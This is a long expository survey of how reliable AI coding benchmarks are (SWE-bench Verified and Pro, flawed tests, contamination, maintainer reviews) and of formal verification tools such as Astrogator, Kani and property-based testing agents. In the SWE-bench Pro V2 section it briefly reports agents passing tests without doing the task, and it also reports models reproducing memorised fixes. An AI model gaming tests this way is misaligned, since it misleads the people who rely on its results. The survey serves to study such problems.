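By February 2026, the best published score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. Another team rechecked every problem the engineers reported.

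The engineers found material flaws in 82 of these 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks (35.5%), the tests were too strict and required particular implementation details. In 26 (18.8%), they checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention. The other 7 (5.1%) had miscellaneous faults.

These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because a strong model often failed them, and unfair tests can cause such failures, so the sample was bound to have a higher share of unfair tests than the full set. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of all 500, which is a minimum because the audit didn't cover the other 362. Even that minimum is well above the 5% to 10% that the research group Epoch AI had estimated earlier. The other 362 tasks probably contain few overly strict tests, since o3 passed them consistently, but they could easily contain overly lenient ones.

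One of the tasks with overly strict tests, pylint-4551, concerns a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs. According to the issue, the tool should use type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds, with `a : String` as the desired output. The developers' solution happened to include a new helper function, `get_annotation`, and their test file imports this function by name. If an agent solves the problem without creating a function of that name in the same place, Python stops with an import error before running any test in the file, and the harness rejects the patch without checking any diagrams.

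The tests for sympy-18199 cover three faults, but the task description mentions only one. The task concerns `nthroot_mod`, a function in a mathematics library that searches for numbers *x* such that *x*^*n* and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. If *a* is divisible by *p*, then *x* = 0 is a solution, but according to the description, the function leaves it out. For example, it misses 0 when *n* is 5, *a* is 289 and *p* is 17, although 289 is 17 × 17. The developers' pull request fixed this fault and two others that users had reported separately. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described fault but failed the tests for the other two.

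If no agent could pass the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. But some models passed tasks that looked nearly impossible, and OpenAI suspected that they had seen the answers.

### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated if its tasks or their solutions were in a model's training data. SWE-bench is likely contaminated, because the projects are public and popular, and the fixes were online for years before anyone tested a model on the tasks.

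OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the issue doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning referred to Django adding a parameter of this name around version 4.1 or 4.2, and the model then added it.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for memorized details of every task in the benchmark, with up to 15 turns. All three models reproduced details of some fixes word for word. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's identification number. These results show that the models had been exposed to some of the tasks, but they don't show how much this raised their scores.

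Contamination and bad tests are separate problems. If a model reproduces the developers' fix from memory, the patch is correct and the tests should accept it. The score is misleading only as a prediction of how well the model will do on code it hasn't seen. An unpublished task can still have tests that reject correct patches. In SWE-bench Verified, however, each problem made the other worse, because an unfair test requires a detail that the description doesn't mention, and a model that has memorized the fix can supply it.

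One way to estimate the effect of contamination is to compare a model's results on code changes made before and after its training data ends. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (Chong, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for GPT-4o on the video software FFmpeg. The model wrote correct patches for 7 of 45 earlier changes and 3 of 30 later ones. The paper calls the drop concerning, but two more correct patches in the later group would have turned it into a rise.

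Another approach is to keep replacing the tasks. *SWE-rebench* (2025) describes an automated pipeline for collecting new ones, with a first benchmark of 294 tasks from 169 repositories. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) instead uses only projects with copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to publish its code on the same terms. The expectation was that AI companies would leave such code out of their training data. The licences seem to have helped only in part. OpenAI's February tests found some contamination there too, though less of it, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both attached footnotes about memorisation to their SWE-bench Pro scores that spring and kept publishing the scores.

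### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 repositories written in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. The tasks again come from past changes, but people added a list of requirements to each description so that agents wouldn't have to guess what the tests check.

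The day after OpenAI's recommendation, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, presented an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with the help of the model Claude. It found that the tests were most often too lenient. One task is to let people register on a website with an invitation and no email address, yet both of its tests supply an email address. The tests for another task require a wrong answer. The developers of a program called flipt added an "is not one of" operator that mistakenly did the same as "is one of". They later corrected it, but the benchmark uses the tests from the original, faulty change, so an agent that implements the operator correctly fails them.

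OpenAI came to a similar view five months later in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 8, 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*). The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter marked 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious, and OpenAI had these reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents inspected the code and ran tests, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers examined each task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. Nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so more may be broken.

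Some of the faults are tiny. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports a task whose description specifies one space where the hidden test requires two.

Models can pass some of the tasks that the audit counted as broken, so the share of broken tasks can't simply be added to a score to correct it. A score of 80.3% means that a model passed about 587 tasks. If 200 tasks were broken, only 531 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, it must have passed at least 105. Some of these may be tasks with tests so lenient that incomplete solutions pass, which also count as broken. But the agents' review put only 4.1% of the benchmark in this category, and the engineers put 9.4% there. Even a model that passed all of those would have needed to pass another 26 to 36 tasks with other faults. Presumably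 it guessed what the tests required or had memorized the developers' fix.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and named no replacement. It also didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks, as Ganhotra complains, so nobody outside the company can check them or compare them with other audits. By contrast, OpenAI released all the developers' ratings for SWE-bench Verified in 2024.

One estimate of how often the tests misjudge patches comes from the company Datacurve, which drew 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks at random, ran ten agent configurations on each three times, and had a language model judge the patches. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the tests accepted 8.5% of wrong patches and rejected 24% of correct ones. Datacurve has an interest in this result because it makes a competing benchmark, DeepSWE, for which the same judge found rates of 0.3% and 1.1%.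 The model judge can also be wrong. Still, DeepSWE's design should reduce such errors. Epoch AI describes its 113 tasks as new and its tests as written by hand to check what the program does, whatever its internal structure.

### The makers' revision

The makers of SWE-bench Pro responded to the growing list of faults with a new version. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, don't dispute OpenAI's findings, which they cite. They report that they repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89:

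| Main defect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the description doesn't mention | 119 | 22 |
| Grading program or environment decides the result | 228 | 19 |
| Tests are too lenient | 1 | 33 |
| Description gives away the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Description contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

These 480 tasks are 66% of the benchmark, but not all of them used to give wrong results. For 223 of them, the only specific change was to files used in grading. Many of these changes just stopped the harness from running a whole project's tests when it needed only a few. The team's two audits flagged 200 tasks, which is a better figure to compare with OpenAI's. Engineers checked every flag and found nothing wrong in 45 of these tasks.

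Each repaired description had to mention every behaviour that the hidden tests checked, but not how the developers had implemented it. The engineers didn't alter tests to fit a description. After each repair, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a solution from the new text. The repair counted only if this solution passed. In all, 23 engineers spent 404 hours, or about two hours for each flagged task.

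In one repaired task, agents had to write a scanner that lists the applications on a Mac. Under the old description, the scanner had to use the folder's name if an application's name was unreadable, so the agents' scanners reported "Sample.app". The correct answer in the test was "Sample", because the developers' code removed the ".app" ending. No agent had solved this task before, but all five systems the team compared solved it once the description mentioned the ending.

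Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the 642 remaining tasks, and every task was solved by at least one system. Flaws in the benchmark therefore seem to have caused most of the failures of strong models on the old version. Agents also sometimes pass tests without doing the task. A leading model had obtained 351 passes in this way on the old version, and only 237 of them remained passes when Dan and colleagues ruled out this behavior.

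Dan and colleagues call a task valid if every solution that satisfies the description passes the tests and every other solution fails. Their checks provide good evidence that a correct solution can pass, since a second person wrote one independently. The evidence that wrong solutions fail is weaker. The engineers wrote almost no new tests, so when they noticed that tests were too lenient, they could only discard the task. In one discarded task, the tests for a new cache, a store of recently used data, checked only how it handled errors, so a cache that never stored or returned anything would have passed. A score of 99.4% therefore doesn't show that 99.4% of the patches are correct.

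### Wrong patches that pass

Researchers had found wrong patches among the accepted ones well before the 2026 audits. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) reports a review of patches written by a GPT-4-based agent that had scored 22.4% on SWE-bench Verified, with 112 patches accepted. The reviewers judged 14 of these incorrect and 11 incomplete. Excluding only those 25 would leave a score higher than the study's corrected 10.0%. The study also excludes patches that may well be correct but were suspicious for other reasons, chiefly that the issue or its discussion already contained the solution.

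In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for wrong patches by generating more tests. They had GPT-4o write new tests for each task, ran them on both the reference solution and the agents' accepted patches, and reviewed by hand any case where the results differed. The reference solution served as the test oracle, as in HumanEval+. Model fees were about $1.60 per task.

In one task, a function that fits a curve to data points was supposed to ignore points with missing values. The project's test used data with missing values in both *x* and *y*. One agent's patch removed the missing values from *x* and *y* separately, then raised an error if the two lists differed in length. The patch passed the project's test but failed a new one in which only *x* had a missing value.

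Yu and colleagues generated new tests for SWE-bench Verified and found 26 tasks whose original tests were too weak. Agents had submitted 584 accepted patches for these tasks, and the new tests showed that 92 of them (15.7%) were wrong. They also fixed the program that reads the test results, which had misread results that ran over several lines. Together, the two corrections exposed 169 wrong patches and changed the rank of about a quarter of the entries on the benchmark's leaderboard. These figures are minimums, because the method finds only errors that the generated tests trigger.

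*SWE-ABS* (2026) describes the developers' tests as necessary but not sufficient, meaning that every correct patch passes them and some wrong ones do too. But pylint-4551 shows that a correct patch can fail them.

SWE-bench requires a test that fails before the fix, but many real changes come without one. Chong and colleagues had GPT-4o and two smaller models attempt 212 small past changes to eight projects written in C. For each change, a model received one file and the developers' description of the change, and had one attempt. The researchers then ran the project's existing tests where they could, and two doctoral students judged every patch by hand.

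On FFmpeg, GPT-4o's patches passed all 56 of the test suites that the researchers ran. But the students judged only 10 of its 75 FFmpeg patches correct, so at least 46 of the 56 passes were for wrong patches. Often the tests didn't check the behaviour that the patch was meant to change. In eight cases, GPT-4o had returned the code unchanged, so it still passed the tests that the project already passed.

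A current agent would do much better on these changes than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but the tests would be just as weak. If a project's tests all pass before a change, passing them afterwards shows only that the change hasn't broken anything they cover.

### Patches that maintainers would merge

A project may not want a patch even if it fixes the reported problem. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects review 296 patches by five models. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. All but 31 of the patches had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

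The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which their projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68%. To allow for this strictness, METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have merged only about half of the models' patches that passed the tests.

The passing patches that the maintainers rejected weren't necessarily all wrong, because a poorly written patch can still satisfy the specification. The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or it was poorly written, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a pull request after the maintainers comment on it. METR suggests that better instructions might solve many of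 the quality problems.

The 31 patches that had failed the tests covered 27 issues, and the maintainers found wrongly rejected patches for only one of these issues. OpenAI found that 59.4% of the tasks it audited were flawed, but it examined tasks that a model had repeatedly failed, and it counted tests that *could* reject a correct patch. METR counted correct patches that the tests had in fact rejected, and a patch that fails an unfair test may be wrong anyway. METR's sample is also small, and one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to 19%.

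The newest model METR tested dates from 2025, but more recent models also do much worse when judged by what maintainers would merge. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades patches by criteria that open-source maintainers wrote for each task, covering design as well as correctness. A patch that misses an essential criterion scores zero. In October 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. The tasks are larger than those in earlier versions of FrontierCode, so the stricter criteria explain only part of the difference from the near-perfect scores on SWE-bench Pro V2.

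## Writing the rules for one domain: Ansible scripts, the Rust standard library and Python packages

SWE-bench and its successors reuse developers' existing tests. Another option is to write rules that a tool can check for many programs. A rule such as "this function never reads past the end of an array" covers inputs that no developer thought to test. But someone has to write the rules and build a tool to check them, so it matters how much of that work can be reused for other programs.

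### A query language for Ansible scripts

Ansible is a language for setting up computers remotely. A script, called a playbook, lists steps such as installing a program or creating a user. Each step calls a module, a ready-made piece of code for that kind of action. The playbook runs on one machine, the controller, and makes changes on others.

Mistakes in Ansible playbooks can be hard to spot. To install the numerical library numpy for all users on Debian Linux, a playbook has to use Debian's package manager and the name "python3-numpy". On Red Hat's version of Linux, several other names and a different installer also work. Someone who doesn't know this can't tell from the code whether a playbook will work. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents Astrogator, a verifier built with such users in mind.

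Astrogator's specifications are queries in a small formal language that reads much like English. If the user wants to move a file, the query might be:

`move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt" to remote "/home/user/data.txt"`

The word "remote" specifies which machine each file is on, which an English description might leave unclear. The user has to read the query and confirm it, because only the user knows what they want. Councilman and colleagues expect language models to eventually translate English descriptions into queries, but they wrote the queries for their experiment by hand.

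Astrogator then compares a playbook with the query in four steps:

1. It looks up facts that the query leaves out, such as the name of the numpy package on each operating system. These come from a knowledge base that the researchers compiled by hand.
2. It translates both the query and the playbook into the State Calculus, a simple language for reading and changing the state of a machine. A state consists of things that may or may not exist, such as files and users, and of their attributes, such as a file's owner. The translation needs a handwritten definition of every module that the playbook calls. The definition of the copy module, for example, gives the destination file the contents of the source file.
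3. A symbolic interpreter works out what the query and the playbook would do on any machine, without running them on a real one. If the program reads an unknown value, such as the operating system, the interpreter puts a symbol in its place. If the program asks whether a file exists, the interpreter follows both possibilities. The result is a list of cases, each with the starting conditions it assumes and the changes that follow.
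4. For every case of the query, Astrogator looks for a compatible case of the playbook that makes at least the same changes.

The last step compares changes rather than final states. Otherwise, a playbook that was supposed to create a file could pass by only checking that the file was already there.

A playbook may do more than the query asks for, or assume more about the machine. If the task is to download a project with git, one playbook might install git first and another might assume it is already installed. Astrogator accepts both and can list the extra actions and assumptions for the user to review.

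### Where Astrogator went wrong

Councilman and colleagues tried Astrogator on 21 common tasks, such as creating a directory or disabling a user's password. Their reference solutions had at most four steps. Six language models each wrote ten playbooks per task, or 1,260 in all. The researchers decided which playbooks were correct by running them on virtual machines and testing the results, except for one task that they judged by hand.

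| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 334 correct playbooks | 277 (83%) | 57 |
| 926 incorrect playbooks | 70 | 856 (92%) |

About 80% of the accepted playbooks were correct, compared with 27% of all playbooks. That is a big improvement, but an error rate of about 20% among accepted playbooks is high for a method meant to give formal guarantees.

Most of these errors came from one task, copying a file from one place to another on the remote machine. None of the 60 playbooks for this task was correct, and the typical mistake was to copy a file from the controller instead. Astrogator accepted 49 of them because the result would be right if the controller had a file with the same contents. Without this task, 93% of the accepted playbooks would have been correct.

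In an ordinary proof, the specification fixes the precondition in advance. Astrogator allows different assumptions for each playbook and relies on the user to reject unreasonable ones. The experiment skipped this review and accepted every playbook that met the query under *some* assumptions. A user who saw that a playbook relied on a matching file on the controller might well have rejected it, but nobody tested whether users notice such assumptions.

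Another seven wrong playbooks did something harmful in addition to what the query asked for. Some always restarted the machine when the task was to restart it only if necessary. Others overwrote a file that they should have created only if it was missing.

The 57 false rejections had simpler causes. In 39 cases, the knowledge base contained only one of several correct answers. For example, one task was to set a system variable. Astrogator expected the line `LC_ALL=C` and rejected playbooks that wrote `LC_ALL="C"`, which works just as well. SWE-bench tests that require a warning with an exact wording have a similar problem. The other 18 playbooks used features that Astrogator doesn't support, and half of these used shell commands, which can do almost anything on a machine.

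For another Ansible task of the same kind, someone only needs to write a new query, often a single line. If the task involves an unfamiliar package or module, they also have to extend the knowledge base or define the module. The query language mainly covers files, packages and users, so other kinds of system configuration would need new vocabulary.

Moving to a different programming language would take much more work. Councilman and colleagues think the State Calculus, the interpreter and the comparison step could be reused for languages such as Bash, whose programs also mostly make changes to a machine. Someone would still have to design a query language, compile a knowledge base, and write a translator with a definition of each command.

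They are less hopeful about general-purpose languages such as Python. Programs in these languages can be about anything, so a query language would either leave out a great deal or fill up with low-level detail. Loops are another obstacle. Astrogator's interpreter handles a loop over an unknown list by running its body once, with one symbol standing for all the items. This works for Ansible's simple loops but may not work for more complicated ones.

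### Harnesses and contracts in Rust

The Rust compiler rules out many memory errors, but programmers can mark code as "unsafe" to perform operations that the compiler can't check. A mistake in such code can cause undefined behaviour, where the language no longer guarantees anything about what the program does. Rust's standard library has about 34,000 functions, of which roughly 7,500 are unsafe and another 3,000 are officially safe but contain unsafe code (Cook, Delmas and colleagues, 2026, *Verifying the Rust Standard Library*).

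In November 2024, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and the Rust Foundation launched a public contest to verify the Rust standard library, according to the Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* (2026). The contest consists of separate challenges, most with rewards of $5,000 to $25,000.

Most of the proofs use Kani, a tool from AWS. Le Blanc and Lam (2025), in *Lessons Learned So Far From a Community Effort to Verify the Rust Standard Library*, explain it with a function that doubles a 32-bit integer. If the input is more than half the largest possible integer, doubling it would overflow, so the function returns "none" instead. Their harness for this function does three things:

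- it takes an arbitrary integer *n*;
- it assumes that *n* is more than half the largest possible integer;
- it calls the function on *n* and requires the result to be "none".

This looks like a unit test, except that *n* has no particular value. Kani turns the harness and the function into a logical formula that has a solution exactly when some *n* breaks the requirement, then passes it to an automatic solver. If the solver finds a solution, Kani can show the programmer a failing input. If the solver proves there is none, the requirement holds for every *n* that the harness allows.

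This function has a bug that the harness can't reveal, because the harness's assumption excludes negative numbers. When the function doubles −2,000,000,000, the result is too small for a 32-bit integer. A harness that called the function on an arbitrary integer would expose the bug, since Kani checks for overflow by default.

Loops are harder for Kani. It copies the body of a loop a fixed number of times and adds a check that the loop never runs more times than that. In *Kani*, Delmas, Hassan and colleagues (2026) tried this on Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The method repeatedly replaces *a* and *b* with *b* and the remainder of *a* divided by *b*, until the remainder is zero. For 64-bit numbers it never takes more than 93 rounds, but the resulting formula was so large that Kani hadn't finished after an hour.

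Programmers can use contracts to avoid the copying. A function contract is a precondition and a postcondition attached to a function, and a loop contract contains an invariant like the ones in the Verus proof for the largest element of a list. With a loop contract, Kani only has to check that the invariant holds at the start and that an arbitrary iteration preserves it.

For Euclid's method, the precondition is that both numbers are positive. The natural postcondition would be that the result divides both of them, but the solver couldn't prove this automatically. Delmas and colleagues settled for the postcondition that the result is greater than zero, which Kani verified in about half a second. A function that always returned 1 would satisfy it too. (It would even satisfy the stronger postcondition, because 1 divides every number.)

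Contracts also save work later, because once Kani has verified a function's contract, it can use the contract in place of the function's code when checking the function's callers.

### How far manual proofs got

The contest is mostly about ruling out undefined behaviour. Only two of the 27 challenges that Le Blanc and Lam examined also required the functions to return the right results. They explain that Rust has an exhaustive list of the causes of undefined behaviour, but people don't agree on what full correctness of the library would cover. The same list applies to all 34,000 functions, so nobody has to decide what to rule out for each one.

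But people still had to write the harnesses and work out the preconditions. By March 2026, contributors had written 725 Kani harnesses by hand, 694 of them with function contracts, and more than 50 proofs with another tool, VeriFast. The number of new contracts had levelled off around October 2025. At about that time, Le Blanc and Lam found Kani contracts on only 361 (4%) of 9,078 functions in the core part of the library that were unsafe or contained unsafe code.

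Some of the manual work was repetitive. Many Rust functions are generic, meaning they accept values of many different types. Kani can check a generic function for only one type at a time, so contributors wrote series of harnesses that differed only in the type.

VeriFast can handle generic functions and data structures of any size, but it requires more work from the person writing the proof. One VeriFast proof covers 19 functions for linked lists, in which each item is stored separately and points to its neighbours. Its author had to define formally what a well-formed list is and write the contracts in terms of that definition. The proof also required small changes to the code, so another tool checks that the changed code does nothing the original couldn't do. All 19 functions share the definition of a well-formed list, but it can't be reused for functions unrelated to linked lists.

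### What Autoharness checks

When the manual work slowed down, the Kani team developed Autoharness, which writes harnesses automatically. Each harness calls a function with an arbitrary value for every argument. If the function has a contract, Kani assumes the precondition and checks the postcondition. Without a contract, it only checks for certain kinds of undefined behaviour, such as reading outside an array, following an invalid pointer or using uninitialised memory.

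Cook and colleagues illustrate this with `wrapping_shl`, a function that shifts the bits of a number to the left. The generated harness calls it with an arbitrary number and an arbitrary shift but ignores the result, so a version that always returned zero would pass.

Autoharness produced harnesses for 16,748 functions, and Kani verified 11,970 of them, or 35% of all functions in the library. Success varied greatly with the kind of function:

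| Kind of function | Harnesses | Verified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 4,645 | 806 | 17% |
| Safe, but containing unsafe code | 1,126 | 970 | 86% |
| Other safe functions | 10,977 | 10,194 | 93% |

The contest exists because of unsafe code, yet unsafe functions had by far the lowest success rate. One likely reason is that many of them work only if the caller ensures certain conditions, for example that a pointer points to valid memory. Unless someone has written these conditions as a precondition, Autoharness also tries inputs that the function was never meant to receive. A failure may then mean only that the function needs a contract. Other harnesses failed because Kani ran out of time or lacked a model of some operation.

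Even a pass can be hard to interpret. Of the 806 unsafe functions that Kani verified, 622 had no contract. Such a function may be harmless for any input, or it may be dangerous in a way that Kani doesn't check, such as breaking Rust's rules on how pointers may share memory. Cook and colleagues treat these functions as candidates for further review.

They report that 989 functions, counting both manual and automatic harnesses, have the strongest guarantee, a proof against a contract. This figure includes all 694 manual harnesses with contracts, so it may count some generic functions more than once. Autoharness skipped another 17,207 functions, more than half of them because they were generic.

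Some knowledge that Autoharness lacks can be supplied once and reused. Rust's `Duration` type, for example, stores a number of nanoseconds that must be below one billion, but the compiler doesn't enforce this limit. If someone writes the limit as part of the type, contracts for all functions that use durations can refer to it.

The effort hasn't found any previously unknown memory-safety vulnerabilities in the library, which suggests that its existing tests are good. It did find some missing "unsafe" markings and incorrect comments. It also found wrong results from some low-level shift operations, but it found these through random testing. Contributors to one challenge first wrote executable models that defined the correct results of 565 such operations, then compared the models' results with the real ones.

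### Rules that a model finds in the documentation

A language model may be able to supply some of this knowledge by reading a function's name, documentation and code. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) tried this on existing Python packages. Their agent was Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.1 with a long prompt. It wrote property-based tests with Hypothesis, a Python tool that generates the test inputs.

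The agent first read a module's code and documentation, and looked at how other code used its functions. It then proposed rules. The prompt included some common patterns to consider, such as that decoding an encoded value should return the original value, and an instruction to test only claims made in the code or its documentation.

Next, the agent wrote the tests and ran them. When a test failed, it had to consider whether the failing input was realistic and whether the code was supposed to follow the rule. If not, it revised the test and ran it again. When a test passed, it had to consider whether the test checked anything worthwhile. Once it concluded that it had found a bug, it wrote a report with the failing input and a short script to reproduce the failure.

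One function in a toolkit for Amazon's cloud service was supposed to split a dictionary, a collection of named values, into smaller pieces. The agent wrote a rule that joining the pieces should give the original dictionary. Tests with Hypothesis showed that the function broke this rule because it returned the first piece over and over. The developers accepted a fix.

The agent went through 933 modules in 100 packages and wrote 984 bug reports, for $5,474 in model fees. Two of the researchers reviewed a random sample of 50 reports. They judged 56% of them to be valid bugs, with a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 70%, and 32% to be both valid and worth reporting to the developers. The reviewers often disagreed before they discussed the cases, so even people can't always tell whether something is a bug.

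Dividing the cost per report, $5.56, by the share of valid reports gives $9.93 per valid bug. Maaz and colleagues call this an upper bound, since developers who know their own code could choose better targets. But it may be too low, because the sample came only from the 80% of reports that a model had rated most highly, and not every valid bug was worth reporting. If none of the remaining reports were valid, the cost would be about $12 per valid bug and about $22 per bug worth reporting.

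The figure also excludes the cost of human review. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues describe a later phase in which three paid experts spent an average of one hour per bug examining the most important reports. An hour of an expert's time costs much more than $10. Better ranking can reduce this cost. When Claude scored all the original reports on a more detailed scale, 18 of the 21 that got the top score were valid.

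Some false alarms came from rules that sounded right but weren't what the developers intended. For example, the agent reported that a function for calculating the date of Easter returned some dates that weren't Sundays. The developers replied that the function was working as intended, because those dates were in the Julian calendar, where the days of the week fall differently.

Another problem is that the test printed in that report ignores every error that occurs while it runs, including a failure of the rule itself, so it can never fail. The failing dates come from a separate script in the same report. Maaz and colleagues mention another run in which the agent noticed this mistake in its own test, corrected it and found a bug.

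These results measure how often the agent's bug reports were correct, but not how many bugs it missed. It may have missed some because it overlooked a rule or wrote one that was too weak. For instance, one rule suggested in the prompt is that a sorted list should contain the same set of elements as the original. A sorting function that removes duplicates would pass this check, because a set doesn't record how often an element occurs.

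Even with a good rule, Hypothesis may not generate an input that breaks it. Developers of s2n-quic, AWS's implementation of a network protocol, ran the same harness as a fuzz test and as a Kani proof. The harness compared a function that calculates how much data fits into a packet with a reference version. Fuzzing tried 16.8 million inputs in over ten minutes and found nothing, while Kani found a failing input in 20 seconds. The bug appeared only near the size at which the packet needs an extra byte to store its length.

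### General and specific rules on the same code

The time library Hifitime allows a more direct comparison, because Kani checked it first against general rules and later against specific ones. The library's author, who had no substantial experience with formal verification, began with 11 harnesses that checked only whether functions could crash. These harnesses exposed eight kinds of bugs that the library's 78 tests had missed. General rules can therefore be worth checking, especially since nobody has to work out what each function is for.

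Delmas and colleagues later added contracts, including a rule that converting a duration to nanoseconds and back should return the same duration. Kani found that it didn't for some negative durations, because the code subtracted a number it should have added. A check for crashes couldn't have found this bug, since the function returned a wrong number without any error. An existing test had listed that wrong number as the expected result.

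The contracts exposed six new bugs. Delmas and colleagues write that the earlier harnesses couldn't have expressed the violated properties. That claim seems too strong, because two of the bugs were crashes caused by extreme inputs, which suitable general harnesses could also have found. The clearest cases for specific rules are the sign error and two bugs in which the library could treat two times or durations as equal and also rank one before the other.

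The project needed 1,674 lines of harness code for about 9,500 lines of program. A researcher chose the functions and an AI assistant drafted the contracts. The researcher then had to review the drafts, because Kani can confirm only that a contract and the code agree. The contract for `normalize`, which puts a duration into standard form, also made other checks faster. Many functions in Hifitime call `normalize`, and without the contract Kani analysed its loop again for every caller. With the contract, checks that had reached a 90-second time limit took less than a second.

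Specific rules also allowed Astrogator to reject a playbook that ran without errors but installed the wrong package. Autoharness has no comparable information about a function without a contract, which is why it could produce 16,748 harnesses without anyone writing one. The Python agent needs no human work before it starts, but people have to check its rules afterwards, at least for the reports they want to act on.

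The agent also had the advantage of testing established packages, whose documentation existed independently of it. Checks on new code written by a model may lack this advantage. If a model misunderstands a task and writes both the function and its documentation, an agent that derives rules from them may adopt the same misunderstanding. Hamidi and colleagues found a similar problem with tests that models wrote from faulty code. Astrogator avoids this problem by taking its rules from a query that the user has confirmed, but someone has to write or check a query for every task.

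## Requiring a proof with the code: Verina, VeriBench, CLEVER and the vericoding benchmark

Several groups have written complete specifications for small programs in advance and built benchmarks from them. A model has to submit a program with a proof that it meets the specification, and a tool checks the proof. Models did very badly at first, but their results depended heavily on the tools they had for finding proofs.

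### A complete proof for the list function

The program below returns the largest element of a list *a* with *n* elements, numbered from 1. The variable *i* counts the elements the program has processed so far, and *m* is the provisional result.

```
m := a[1]
i := 1
while i < n:
    i := i + 1
    if a[i] > m:
        m := a[i]
return m
```

The proof uses a loop invariant that holds every time the program is about to test the loop condition. Its last two parts are the statements from the Verus proof described earlier, and the first keeps track of *i*:

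- 1 ≤ *i* ≤ *n*;
- for every position *k* from 1 to *i*, *a*[*k*] ≤ *m*;
- for at least one position *k* from 1 to *i*, *a*[*k*] = *m*.

Before the loop, *i* is 1 and *m* is *a*[1]. The program has read one element, and *m* equals it, so all three parts hold. This step needs the precondition that the list isn't empty, because an empty list has no *a*[1].

Suppose the invariant holds at the start of an iteration and *i* < *n*. The program adds 1 to *i*, so *i* is still at most *n*, and compares *a*[*i*] with *m*. If *a*[*i*] is larger, it becomes the new *m*. All earlier elements were at most the old *m*, so they are smaller than the new one, which occurs at position *i*. If *a*[*i*] isn't larger, *m* stays the same and is still one of the elements seen and at least as large as all of them. The invariant therefore holds again in both cases.

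After the loop, *i* < *n* is false. Since *i* ≤ *n*, *i* = *n*, so the second and third parts of the invariant become the postcondition. The loop ends because *n* − *i* falls by 1 in every round and can't go below zero.

Each of the two faulty versions from earlier fails at one of these steps. If the loop stops one element early, the invariant holds throughout, but at the end it covers only the first *n* − 1 elements. If *m* starts at 0, the proof fails before the loop, because 0 may not be in the list.

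### Solvers and proof checkers

In Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, and in Verus, people write the precondition, the postcondition and the invariant next to the code. The tool turns the steps of the proof into logical formulas called verification conditions and passes them to an automatic solver. As in Kani, the solver proves a condition by showing that no values make it false, so nobody has to write out the two cases for the new element.

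Harder programs need more hints, such as statements that must hold partway through the code. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out in *VERINA* that the solvers can handle only some kinds of reasoning, and that their proofs can be brittle and hard to debug.

Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant, requires an explicit proof. This is usually written as a series of commands called tactics, which do things like split the argument into cases or apply a known theorem. Lean turns the tactics into a detailed proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. A faulty tactic can't get a wrong proof accepted unless the kernel is faulty too. With Dafny and Verus, users have to trust the solver and the program that generates the conditions it checks.

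Lean programs often use recursion instead of loops. Proofs about them then use induction, and the induction hypothesis serves the same purpose as a loop invariant. Lean can display what remains to be proved after each tactic, and this output can show where a model's proof fails.

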